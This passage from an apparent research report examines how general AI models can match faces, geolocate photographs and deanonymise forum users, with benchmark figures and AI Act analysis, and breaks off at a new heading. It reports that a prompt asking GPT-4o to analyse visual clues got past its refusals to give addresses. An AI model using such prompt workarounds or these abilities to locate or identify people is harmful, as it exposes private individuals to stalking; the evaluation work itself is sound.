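A model's image encoder is the part that turns a picture into numbers. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 publicly available models, using their encoders to compare faces without further training. The easiest of the face sets was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. The LFW test used 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs.

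The best encoder on LFW was OpenCLIP-H-14, from an open reproduction of CLIP. It found 96.77% of the true matches at a false match rate of 1%. The table gives the true match rates of five encoders at that false match rate.

| Encoder | What it learned from | LFW | Frontal face against profile | 5-year age gap | 30-year age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H-14 | Captioned web pictures | 96.77% | 64.71% | 58.23% | 20.83% |
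| CLIP-L-14-336 | Captioned web pictures | 91.73% | 86.20% | 64.40% | 21.03% |
| ALIGN | Captioned web pictures | 50.67% | 27.97% | 19.53% | 3.83% |
| DINOv2-Large | Pictures without captions | 31.30% | 11.20% | 13.17% | 1.40% |
| SAM-ViT-Large | Pictures with objects outlined | 5.33% | 3.00% | 4.03% | 1.70% |

The best result was 21.23% across a 30-year age gap and 43.33% on a version of LFW with large differences in pose. These conditions matter to a shop that wants to recognise banned customers, because its camera films people from above or from the side and its pictures of them may be several years old.

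Size doesn't explain the differences between models. InternVL3-38B, with 38 billion parameters, scored 47.50% on LFW, about half the score of OpenCLIP-H-14, which has about one billion.

### Asking a chat model

Most people use a vision-language model by typing questions and never see the encoder's numbers. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave open models two photographs at a time and asked whether both photographs showed the same person, yes or no. Each of their six main tests had 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person, so guessing would score 50%.

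Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct did best among the general models, scoring 93.28% on LFW and averaging 81.10% over the six tests. A purpose-built face recognition model scored 99.83% and 97.31%. Many chat models scored at or near 50%.

LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50% on every test, as it would if it gave the same answer to every pair. Yet its encoder found 91.73% of the true matches on LFW in the benchmark by Sony and colleagues. Someone who tested the model only by chatting with it would conclude that it can't match faces, but a user who downloaded it could use its encoder to match them quite well. InternVL3-38B showed the opposite pattern, answering 90.10% of the LFW questions correctly despite its mediocre encoder score. The two scores measure different things, so a developer needs both tests.

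Error rates also differ by demographic group. On a set of photographs sorted by group, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct was right for 76.68% of the pairs labelled Caucasian and 60.40% of those labelled African. The purpose-built model stayed between 97.73% and 99.33% for all four groups.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test commercial models because of the licences on the face datasets, so their figures cover only open models from 2025 and earlier. The strongest current models may do considerably better.

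### General models against purpose-built ones

OpenCLIP looks close to a professional system at a false match rate of 1%, but much worse under the stricter settings that professional systems use. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) compared every possible pair of LFW photographs, including more than 87 million pairs of different people, at a false match rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The best general model, BLIP2-O-6.7B, found 82.04% of the true matches, while AdaFace, an openly available face recognition model, found 99.27%.

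The gap was wider on a larger collection with 50,000 people. At a false match rate of 0.001%, BLIP2-O-6.7B found 37.62% of the true matches, while AdaFace found 98.31%. Sony and colleagues cite recent tests by NIST, the US standards institute, in which the leading system missed only 0.07% of true matches between visa photographs at a false match rate of 0.01%.

The general models recognise people partly by features outside the face. OpenCLIP-H-14 found 64.97% of the true matches when the researchers cropped the pictures tightly, and 81.73% when the pictures included ears, hair and shoulders. AdaFace did worse on the wider pictures. Two news photographs from the same evening may show the same haircut and collar, so LFW may overstate the accuracy of a model that uses such clues. The clues would be less useful for identifying a banned customer who returns in a different coat.

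General models can still improve the results of specialised ones. Averaging the scores of BLIP2-O-6.7B and AdaFace raised AdaFace's true match rate from 72.64% to 83.31% on one difficult set, at a false match rate of one in a million. Sony and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, 4,000 pairs that AdaFace found hard. GPT-4o judged 74.45% of them correctly, compared with 41.98% for AdaFace, but the comparison is skewed against AdaFace because it had got all 2,000 different-person pairs wrong. On a broader selection of pairs, combining the two models' scores brought no improvement.

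A user can also narrow the gap with a little training. According to *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025), CLIP and DINOv2 perform worse than dedicated face networks as released but become competitive after fine-tuning, even on limited data. Because users can fine-tune an open-weight model, its scores at release are a lower bound on how well it can recognize faces.

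### Combining several models' judgements

An experiment from August 2026 seems to reverse the ranking. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) built 200,000 pairs of photographs from LFW, half of them true matches. Four open vision-language models each gave every pair a similarity score between 0 and 1 and a written justification. In a further round, another model made the final decision after receiving the judgements of two models. The researchers tried twelve combinations of models and varied whether the deciding model received only the scores or also the justifications, the photographs or both.

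The main measure for comparing systems was the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs. Gemma4-31B alone had an equal error rate of 1.30%, which fell to 1.06% when it was also given the photographs and the judgements of two other models. The best of three purpose-built face models had a rate of 5.57%.

At a false match rate of 0.01%, however, the same combination missed 30.52% of true matches, compared with 21.38% for Gemma4-31B alone and 6.13% for AdaFace. One likely reason is that the chat models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

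The face models' poor equal error rates also need explaining. AdaFace missed less than 1% of the true matches on LFW in the comparison by Sony and colleagues, but in the fusion experiment it missed 6.05% at a false match rate of 0.1%, and almost the same share when the permitted rate was ten times lower. Because the stricter threshold made so little difference, the misses probably come from an earlier step. The software that crops the face may have picked the wrong person in group photographs, whereas the chat models saw the whole picture. Estrada-Real and colleagues also warn that LFW is public and may have been in the models' training data. The experiment is good evidence that general models now match faces well on easy pictures, but weak evidence that they have overtaken purpose-built systems.

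### From one pair to a million people

Face identification means finding out who a pictured person is, often by searching a gallery, a stored set of known faces. Suppose a police force has a photograph of an unknown woman and a gallery of one million people. The software compares her with everyone in it. At a false match rate of 1%, the expected number of false matches is

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 per search.

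A model can be good at verification but still poor at mass identification. At a true match rate of 96.77%, the woman is probably among the matches if the gallery contains her, but the police would have to rule out about 10,000 other people. Tightening the threshold to a false match rate of 0.001% would reduce the false matches to about ten. Based on the figures for the 50,000-person collection, BLIP2-O-6.7B would then find her a little more than a third of the time, while AdaFace would nearly always find her.

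The shop can tolerate a higher false match rate because its gallery holds only 20 banned customers. If the errors are independent, a rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 18% of innocent visitors, or about 90 a day if the shop has 500 visitors. At 0.01%, there would be about one false alarm a day. The best general models would still recognise roughly four in five banned customers at that rate, if the shop's pictures were as easy as those in LFW.

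Search software can also rank the gallery and show only the closest faces. Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, tested this by finding the closest match for each of the 202,599 photographs in CelebA among all the others. The match showed the same person 80.95% of the time with the best CLIP model and 87.61% with an ordinary face recognition library. The CLIP result is closer to identification than the police example would suggest, but CelebA has about 20 pictures of each celebrity, which gave each search around 19 chances to succeed, and it covers some 10,000 people rather than a million.

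Bhat and Jain warn that image search engines built on CLIP could "inadvertently function as face recognition engines". They add that the numbers CLIP produces arguably count as biometric identifiers under BIPA. A company may offer such a search to help customers find pictures of sofas. If a customer uploads a portrait instead, the software ranks the pictures in the same way.

### Names in captions

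The naming ability has a fairly clear cause. Web captions that name the people pictured amount to a set of identity labels that nobody set out to compile. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested this cause directly:

1. They started from a collection of 2.8 million captioned pictures whose compilers had replaced people's names with general words such as "actor".
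2. They added captioned photographs of 100 celebrities, with their names, and left out another 100 celebrities for comparison.
3. They trained 18 CLIP models from scratch, varying the design and the number of photographs per added celebrity from 1 to 75.
4. They showed each model up to 30 photographs of a person and offered it 1,000 names, using 21 phrasings such as "a photo of" followed by the name. A person counted as recognised if the right name won most often under at least one phrasing.

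With 75 photographs per person, the models recognised more than 95% of the added celebrities and fewer than 1.8% of those left out. With ten photographs per person, one model recognised about two thirds of the added celebrities, and with one photograph per person among 2.8 million, it recognised 24.9%. The low rate for the celebrities left out rules out most explanations based on what a name suggests, since they had names too.

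Such captions are hard to avoid in web data. Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for 507 well-known actors in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and found all of them.

A model called Reserve was trained on videos, in which names appear only when someone speaks them and the subtitles record them. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) reports that the model was much worse than CLIP at picking the right celebrity from 120 options, a test on which CLIP scored 86%. This result also supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in many other ways.

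### Telling strangers apart

Named captions can't fully explain why a model can compare two people it has never seen. The need to tell millions of pictures apart may also push a model to register fine detail, and faces contain a lot of it. The best evidence comes from infrared iris scans, because they hardly ever appear on the web with captions naming the person. Sony and colleagues also tested the encoders on such scans, and the best result on one set was a true match rate of 97.55% at a false match rate of 1%. The scans came from one sensor under controlled conditions, which makes the task easier than matching snapshots.

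DINOv2 is a useful case because it learned without captions, and *DINOv2* (2023) reports that its developers blurred identifiable faces in the web pictures they collected. Its four versions found between 24.73% and 31.30% of the true matches on LFW, far above the 1% expected from guessing but far below CLIP's results. Some of these matches may again be due to hair and clothing.

Training on captions doesn't guarantee a strong ability to recognise faces either. ALIGN's developers trained it on more than a billion captioned web pictures, but it found only about half of the true matches on LFW. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) cites earlier findings that units which respond selectively to faces develop in networks trained to recognise objects, and exist even in untrained networks. But a network can respond to faces in general without being able to tell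 whose they are.

It is misleading to call CLIP's ability to name celebrities "untrained". The captions in its training data linked photographs of famous people to their names, much as the makers of a purpose-built face model label photographs with identities. OpenAI neither chose the task nor advertised it, but the training rewarded it, so "undeclared" is more accurate. "Untrained" better describes the model's ability to compare strangers, since no labels identified which photographs showed the same person.

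Most of the face tests use celebrities or other people whose pictures are common online. A model's training data may have included pictures of the same people with their names, so the model could score lower on private individuals.

### Training on blurred faces

If named faces produce the ability, a developer could remove the names, the faces or both. Removing faces reduces general performance only slightly. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, obscured the faces in a standard set of object photographs and found that recognition accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. *DataComp* (2023) describes a large public collection of captioned pictures in which faces are blurred by default, and reports that the blurring has a negligible effect on performance.

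*Privacy Blur* (2025) reports how a CLIP-type model trained from scratch scored on a standard test of naming objects. The model scored 64.83% when trained on the original pictures, 64.35% when trained with faces blurred, and 64.83% when trained with each face reduced to a single block of colour.

These figures measure how much hiding faces lowers a model's performance, not how much face recognition it prevents. The clearest test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on images with the faces hidden, and compare them on LFW and harder test sets. The scores of existing models are only suggestive. SAM, which did worst in the table, learned from photographs whose faces its developers had removed, according to *Segment Anything* (2023). But its low score could also come from its training task, outlining objects, which hardly requires distinguishing one person from another.

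Blurring may not be enough, however. Yang and colleagues found that features learned from pictures with obscured faces worked just as well for classifying facial attributes as features learned from unobscured ones. This helps the captioning company, whose blind users want to know who is smiling, but it also suggests that a model can quickly recover sensitivity to faces.

Blurring doesn't reliably hide the faces in the stored training pictures either. *Privacy Blur* describes an attack by someone who knows the exact blur settings. The researchers tested the attack on digits and licence plates, because identifying real people would have raised ethical problems. On photographs of house numbers, a digit reader was right 56.77% of the time after blurring and 84.22% of the time after the attack. Reducing the picture to coarse blocks resisted the attack almost completely.

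### What a developer intends and what it can expect

The stated-intent view is weak here because outsiders can learn little about what the captioning company's model can do from the company's declared purpose. A company that trains a model on captioned web pictures may well end up with one that matches faces, and its product plan will look the same whether the model finds 50% of the true matches or 97%.

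Defenders of the intent view can reasonably reply that a rule aimed at companies that build face recognition still covers the most dangerous systems, since anyone who wants to search a million faces can download AdaFace and get far better results than from a captioning model. This reply is weaker for the shop with its 20 banned customers, or for a search engine that already runs on CLIP, because the general model is good enough to be useful there and nobody needs a specialised one.

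This evidence gives more support to the foreseeability view. CLIP's developers published their celebrity test in 2021, and others have since repeated and extended the finding on dozens of models. Birch never looked for face matching, but it can't reasonably call the ability a surprise if it trained on web pictures with the names left in the captions. The kind of purpose statement CNIL recommends could have listed face matching before training began, regardless of the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow.

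However, Birch could have predicted only that its model would have some ability to recognize faces, not whether that ability would be good enough to use, because encoders trained on captioned web pictures differ so much. If Birch strips the names from its captions, it can expect the next model to be much worse at naming people, but it will have to test that model to find out how well it compares two strangers' faces.

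## Can such abilities be found before release? The case of photo geolocation

The captioning company warned in its purpose statement that its model might become able to work out where someone took a picture. To find out whether the model has this ability, the company needs a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, including things nobody built it to do. Photo geolocation, working out a photograph's location from what it shows, is a good case for judging such tests because researchers have tried it on dozens of models and anyone who knows the true coordinates can check the answers.

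### How a general model locates a photograph

Phones often store coordinates in a picture's file, but deleting them doesn't remove clues to the location from the picture itself. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street corner. The language on a shop sign suggests a few countries, and the road markings rule out some of them. Roof tiles and trees narrow the region. The name of the shop, or a station in the background, may identify the street. A general model learns to link such details to places from captions and ordinary text during training.

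Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro explain its guesses at the locations of 300 street panoramas, and used another model to sort the clues in those explanations. Building style appeared in 97% of them. Guesses that cited stations or bus stops had the smallest average errors, followed by those that cited written text. A model's explanation may leave out what drove its answer, so covering a clue is a better test. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, showed OpenAI's o3 a church in Suzhou with a distinctive steel cross, and o3 named the church. With the cross covered, o3 identified only the city. But when Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, removed the shopfront that seemed to reveal the location of a street in Ohio, the model they tested still named the right city from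 other clues. This is a problem for defences that alter images.

Systems built for photo geolocation work differently from general-purpose models. Some divide the globe into cells and learn to pick the one where a photograph was taken. Another, GeoCLIP, was trained on 4.72 million photographs labelled with coordinates and matches a new picture to the location that fits it best. It can't use the name on a street sign to work out which town the street is in.

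Some general models have overtaken purpose-built ones in geolocation, whereas in face recognition purpose-built systems were still well ahead under strict conditions. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on 2,524 street pictures of places where people had checked in with the Foursquare app. GeoCLIP, a purpose-built model, located 2.58% of the pictures to within 500 metres, compared with 5.31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 11.10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A specialised system that consults maps reached 9.09% when allowed four attempts.

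### Which photographs to use

The choice of test photographs can decide the result. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four collections, asking for a country, city, neighbourhood and coordinates each time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which did best, came within 1 km for 61% of the pictures in a collection resembling social media posts, but for 23.2% and 19.1% of those in two collections from the photo-sharing site Flickr. On 500 street views from around the world, it came within 100 km, a far easier target, only 11.6% of the time.

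About 85% of the pictures in the social media collection contain text, so the 61% partly measures how well a model reads signs. In Zhang and Cheng's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km for 49% of the panoramas, so Grainge and colleagues' conclusion that current models do poorly on generic street views is too broad. Those panoramas show four directions at once and come from within 10 km of the centres of very large cities, while the harder collection includes rural areas. A developer who tested only on country lanes could honestly report that its model had almost no ability to locate pictures, and miss its ability to locate a photograph taken outside a café.

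Photographs already online raise another problem, because the model may have seen them in training with a caption that names the place. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking 500 new photographs in California with iPhones, including selfies they staged outside homes. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models' scores on two sets of locations: 42 rounds from championships of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene, and 80 new locations picked for the benchmark. Models might have memorised the championship answers, which had been broadcast, but 19 of the 23 models scored higher on the new locations, so memory probably didn't inflate the championship scores.

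The captioning company should choose pictures like those its users will upload, such as kitchens, front doors and friends at a bus stop. It should take the pictures itself, in several countries.

### Distances and refusals

Evaluators must also decide how close a guess must be to count. Luo and colleagues took their threshold from California law, which treats location data as precise if it places someone within 1,850 feet, or about 564 metres. That distance is suitable for assessing the risk from a stalker looking for a house, but a much wider one is suitable when a government only wants to know which country a dissident fled to. On the street panoramas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses were within 1 km of the true location 49% of the time and within 25 km 81.7% of the time.

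An evaluator also has to decide how to score a model's refusals. Grainge and colleagues counted refusals and unusable answers as misses. On their social media pictures, o3 came within 1 km of the true location only 37% of the time, far behind GPT-4.1, although it was the best of all 25 models at naming cities and countries. Across the four collections, o3 gave no usable answer about a third of the time. Such a low score can reflect an output restriction, which stops a model from giving certain answers without removing the ability.

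When Luo and colleagues asked only "Where is it?", OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a usable address for just 12.95% of the photographs. For the photographs it had not answered, they then asked it to analyse the visual clues before giving an address. It now answered 73.8% of them, and it placed 11.6% of them within 564 metres. A company that had tested only the simple question would have concluded that the model was cautious, even though adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to get an answer for most of the remaining photographs.

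The newest test has the same problem on a larger scale. In the championship rounds that Mao and colleagues ran, 45.7% scored zero, mostly because the model declined to guess or used up its 40 steps without answering. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points out of 5,000 on the new locations, but 4,324 on those where it answered. The second figure may overstate its ability, because it may have answered only the easier ones. Reporting both figures and the share of refusals helps a reader see how well the model might do if a user persuaded it to guess.

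### The bare model and the finished product

A developer usually tests a model through a programming interface, where it receives a picture and returns text. The product may also let the model zoom in, search the web and consult maps. Luo and colleagues point out that the version of o3 in their main test had no such tools, so the test understated what o3 could do on OpenAI's website. On 50 further Street View pictures from across the United States, o3 came within 564 metres of the true location 16% of the time without tools and 34% with them. Its median error fell from 6.42 km to 1.09 km.

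They also retried about 30 photographs that o3 had failed on, this time on the website. The median error fell from 64.19 km to 26.72 km. This is weaker evidence because the photographs were chosen for their bad first guesses, so any second attempt would tend to be somewhat more accurate.

Tools can help a model locate some photographs but not others. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around o3 that can crop a photograph to its useful details and search the web for similar pictures. On photographs with few clues, the agent named the right country 40.1% of the time, compared with 35.5% for o3 alone, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. But on moderately easy photographs it did slightly worse than o3 alone, probably because the search returned places that merely looked similar.

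Mao and colleagues found much larger differences. In their main setting, a model could turn, zoom and walk through Street View for up to 40 steps. They then changed one condition at a time. The table gives average scores out of 5,000 on the 42 championship rounds.

| Model | Main setting | 80 steps | No walking | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,594 | 4,646 | 4,551 |
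| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 4,407 | 4,100 | 2,388 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,016 | 3,038 | 2,668 | 3,999 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 2,744 | 3,939 | 0 |

With web search, Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps on searching and scored no points on the 42 places. Without walking, it usually gave an answer and scored nearly 4,000 points on the same places. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, was far more likely to guess when it had web search.

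*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that exploring helped. At 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 118.5 km when it received four views joined into one image, and 5 km when it could take up to eight actions to look and walk around. The two findings are compatible because a model in the "no walking" condition could still turn and zoom. The benefit seems to come from being able to choose a view and see it at full size.

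A model's measured ability depends on the settings used in the test. An evaluator should therefore try several and report the best result as well as the average, because someone who wants an address will keep whichever method works. A company also has to test again when it changes the product. If the captioning company adds web search a year after release, the old result no longer describes the product, even though the model's parameters are the same.

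### Better than whom?

A model's score is more informative next to a human score, but the choice of people matters as much as the choice of photographs. Luo and colleagues recruited 268 people online who could search the web but had little experience of the task. They came within 564 metres for 6.01% of the California photographs. With a single guess, o3 came that close for 14.73%, GPT-5 for 17.40% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.73%.

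In the test by Mukherjee and colleagues, the best models easily beat the six volunteers, who had beginner to intermediate experience of GeoGuessr and a median error of 995.9 km. In championship play, the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, which corresponds to an error of about 70 km. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, averaged the equivalent of 207 km in the main setting. Mao and colleagues treat this comparison as only a rough guide because the players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had more time but no map. Newer models may already match the championship players.

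For privacy, the comparison with ordinary people is more useful. Some experts have been able to find a house from a selfie for years, but they are few and their work takes time. A chat service gives something like their skill to people who have none, such as a jealous former partner.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Testing the finished model comes too late for a company that must state its purpose before training. The company would have to predict the ability from earlier or smaller models, and researchers disagree about how far that is possible.

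*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic at small sizes and improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities arrive like this, a developer can't foresee them.

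Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps result from how answers are scored. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, progress was gradual. They found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks occurred under two all-or-nothing scores.

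"Within 1 km" is an all-or-nothing score too. Suppose the captioning company trains six versions of its model, and the median error shrinks by the same factor, about 3.2, each time. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them between 0.32 and 3.2 times the median. If *m* is the median error in kilometres, the share of guesses within *r* km is

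Φ(2 × log₁₀(*r*/*m*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Version | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 km | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 32 km | 42% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10 km | 79% | 2% |
| 4 | 3.2 km | 96% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 km | 99.7% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.32 km | almost 100% | 84% |

A company that tracked only the last column would have seen almost no ability for three versions, then a rise from 2% to 50% over the next two. If it had also tracked the 25 km column, it would have had warning by version 2.

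Real errors don't follow such a neat curve. Zhang and Cheng found that models tend to be either very close or very far off, presumably because they either recognise a decisive clue or fall back on a vague one. When errors are split this way, the median can be the misleading figure. Suppose a model places 45% of pictures within 1 km and misses the rest by about 1,000 km. Its median error is about 1,000 km. If the next version places 55% within 1 km, the median drops below 1 km, although the share of good guesses rose by only ten points. A developer should therefore look at the whole spread of errors.

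Grainge and colleagues tested three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The models located 9%, 31% and 36% of the social media pictures to within 1 km. Their accuracy in naming the country, averaged over all four collections, was 59.0%, 56.6% and 65.7%. Someone tracking only country accuracy would have seen no progress between the two smaller models, even though the share of guesses within 1 km more than tripled. Three models can't settle the general dispute, but they show how much the warning depends on the measure.

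Later work partly supports each side. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their training error falls below a certain value, even when the scoring is gradual. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in the same year that fine-tuning small models on a task can help predict when larger models will be able to do it without fine-tuning. This is encouraging for developers, but the method only works for tasks they have already thought of.

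Schaeffer's argument also doesn't make a jump in ability harmless. The difference between missing a woman's home by 10 km and by 300 metres matters a great deal to her, even if the error shrank smoothly. The argument is mainly useful for answering a developer who calls the result unforeseeable, since that claim is hard to defend if a gradual measure was available and the developer didn't use it.

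### What the AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, only providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have a general duty to evaluate their models for such dangers. Article 55(1) requires them to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A captioning company with a smaller model would normally have no such duty, no matter how accurately its model could locate people's homes.

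Providers in the class can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* dates the final text to 10 July 2025. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter named o3 as one of the models it covers, so the question of geolocation is a real one.

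Under the Code, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None concerns identifying or locating people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they start from a list of risk types that includes risks to fundamental rights. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, so a provider that follows the process should at least consider whether its model can find people's homes. But it may then conclude that the risk isn't systemic and not test for it.

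That conclusion depends on how one reads the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider could argue that many ordinary models can locate photographs, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The digital rights group CDT objected to this kind of narrow reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), after the drafters put privacy on a list of optional risks. It pointed out that Recital 110 of the Act mentions harm to privacy. The definition also refers to a model's reach, and the better models are more widely used as well as more accurate. CDT has the stronger case for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the Code lets the provider make the first decision.

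Where the Code does require a test, its standards for method are fairly demanding. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life cycle, not a single check before release. Although the chapter covers models rather than finished AI systems, it calls for evaluators to give a model tools like those it will have in use, so an evaluation of o3 without web search would fall short. The chapter is not very clear about location privacy, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test for foreseeable harms.

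Developers sometimes run these tests anyway and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, included a geolocation test. OpenAI acknowledged the danger to people who don't want to be found, but considered it limited because the model could seldom locate a picture more precisely than the city. Two years later, Grainge and colleagues found that a successor, GPT-4 Turbo, located 60% of their social media pictures to within 1 km. This is a reason to repeat the test with every new model, though it doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, because the photographs were different. OpenAI's card for o3, published in April 2025, included results on whether the model refused to identify people in pictures, but none on geolocation. Luo and colleagues published their first results on o3 the same month.

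### Abilities nobody thought to test

A successful test proves that a model has an ability, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Suppose the captioning company tests its model on 300 photographs and no guess falls within 1 km of the correct location. If the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting no successes. The company can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1% for similar photographs, with the same prompt and tools. If users upload a million such photographs a day, a rate just under 1% could still expose thousands of locations daily.

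More photographs reduce that uncertainty, but they don't help the company find an ability it never considered. Luo and colleagues included 46 pictures whose location clues were mainly in reflections on car bodies or windows, and o3's median error on them was 4.71 km. They thought of reflections because a stalker in Japan had found a singer's home from the reflection in her eyes in a selfie. Without that crime, they might not have tested reflections, though o3 would still have had the ability.

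A law could reduce the problem by making developers run a published list of tests, which would end Birch's advantage in not looking. Geolocation and face matching would belong on the list. A regulator would have to keep adding to it, probably after outside researchers discovered a new ability or someone misused one. Developers could also pay testers to explore a model without a list, and could monitor how people use it after release. Neither method is guaranteed to find an ability, and developers can't monitor how people use open-weight models. A rule that attached duties to every ability a model has, known or unknown, would therefore hold Alder liable for abilities that its testers had looked for in good faith and missed.

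## Does anonymous data stay anonymous when models can re-identify people?

Re-identification means linking data stripped of names back to the people it describes. It matters more to data law than face matching or geolocation because it can decide whether the law applies. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so a company can keep a truly anonymous file indefinitely and use it for any purpose until someone can work out who the people in it are.

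Suppose the captioning company saves the questions its blind users ask, to learn which ones the model answers badly. It deletes the pictures, names and account numbers. Over a year, one user's questions mention a tram stop, a guide dog called Biscuit, a choir concert and the label on a box of epilepsy tablets. A few years ago, an investigator might have needed a day to identify her. An AI agent, a model that can search the web and carry out a task in many steps, might need a few minutes. The company's purpose hasn't changed, but its file may have become personal data, including data about her health.

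### The test in Recital 26

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller or someone else could identify her by "means reasonably likely to be used". Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* quotes the factors to consider, which include the cost and time of identification and "the available technology at the time of the processing".

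The holder's declared purpose is not on that list. The GDPR also counts storage as processing, so a company that still has an old file in 2026 is processing it in 2026, and the technology available then is relevant to whether the file is anonymous. A file that was anonymous when the company made it can therefore become personal data while in storage.

The EU's Court of Justice limited the test in *Breyer*, a 2016 case about website visitors' IP addresses. A means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. Cheap AI agents reduce the effort but don't change what the law prohibits.

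### Agents that name people

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. The links gave the researchers the right answers. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search who the person was. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Two measures describe the result:

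- **Recall** is the share of findable people whom the agent named correctly: 226 of 338, or 67%.
- **Precision** is the share of its answers that were right: 226 of 251, or 90%.

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

To test matching at scale, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. Software shortlisted the accounts most similar to each profile, and language models then picked one and rated their confidence. When the researchers accepted only the most confident answers, to reach 99% precision, recall was 45.1%. An older statistical method had a recall of 0.1%, but it was designed for film ratings and the researchers had to adapt it to jobs and cities.

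Everyone in that test had an account to find. Someone who searches for real people will often look for a person who isn't there, and any name the system then gives is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of people searched for who are present, *t* the share of those whom the system names correctly, *w* the share of those to whom it gives a wrong name, and *f* the share of absent people to whom it gives any name. Then

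precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose *t* is 50%, and *w* and *f* are both 1%. Precision is 98% if everyone is present, but it falls to 33% if only one person in a hundred is present, which means two of every three names are wrong.

In another test, on Reddit users, the researchers estimate that the system could still find about 9% of the people present, at 90% precision, even if only one in 10,000 of the people it searched for were present. That would require it to name an absent person no more than about once in a million tries. The researchers tested 5,000 absent people, far too few to measure such a low rate.

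People who link a forum account to their CV are not trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured is probably higher than it would be for ordinary accounts. They expect wrong guesses to be no more common, but precision would still fall because fewer of the guesses would be correct. If the agent had found only 50 of the 338 people and still made 25 wrong guesses, its precision would have been 67%.

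### The scientists' interviews

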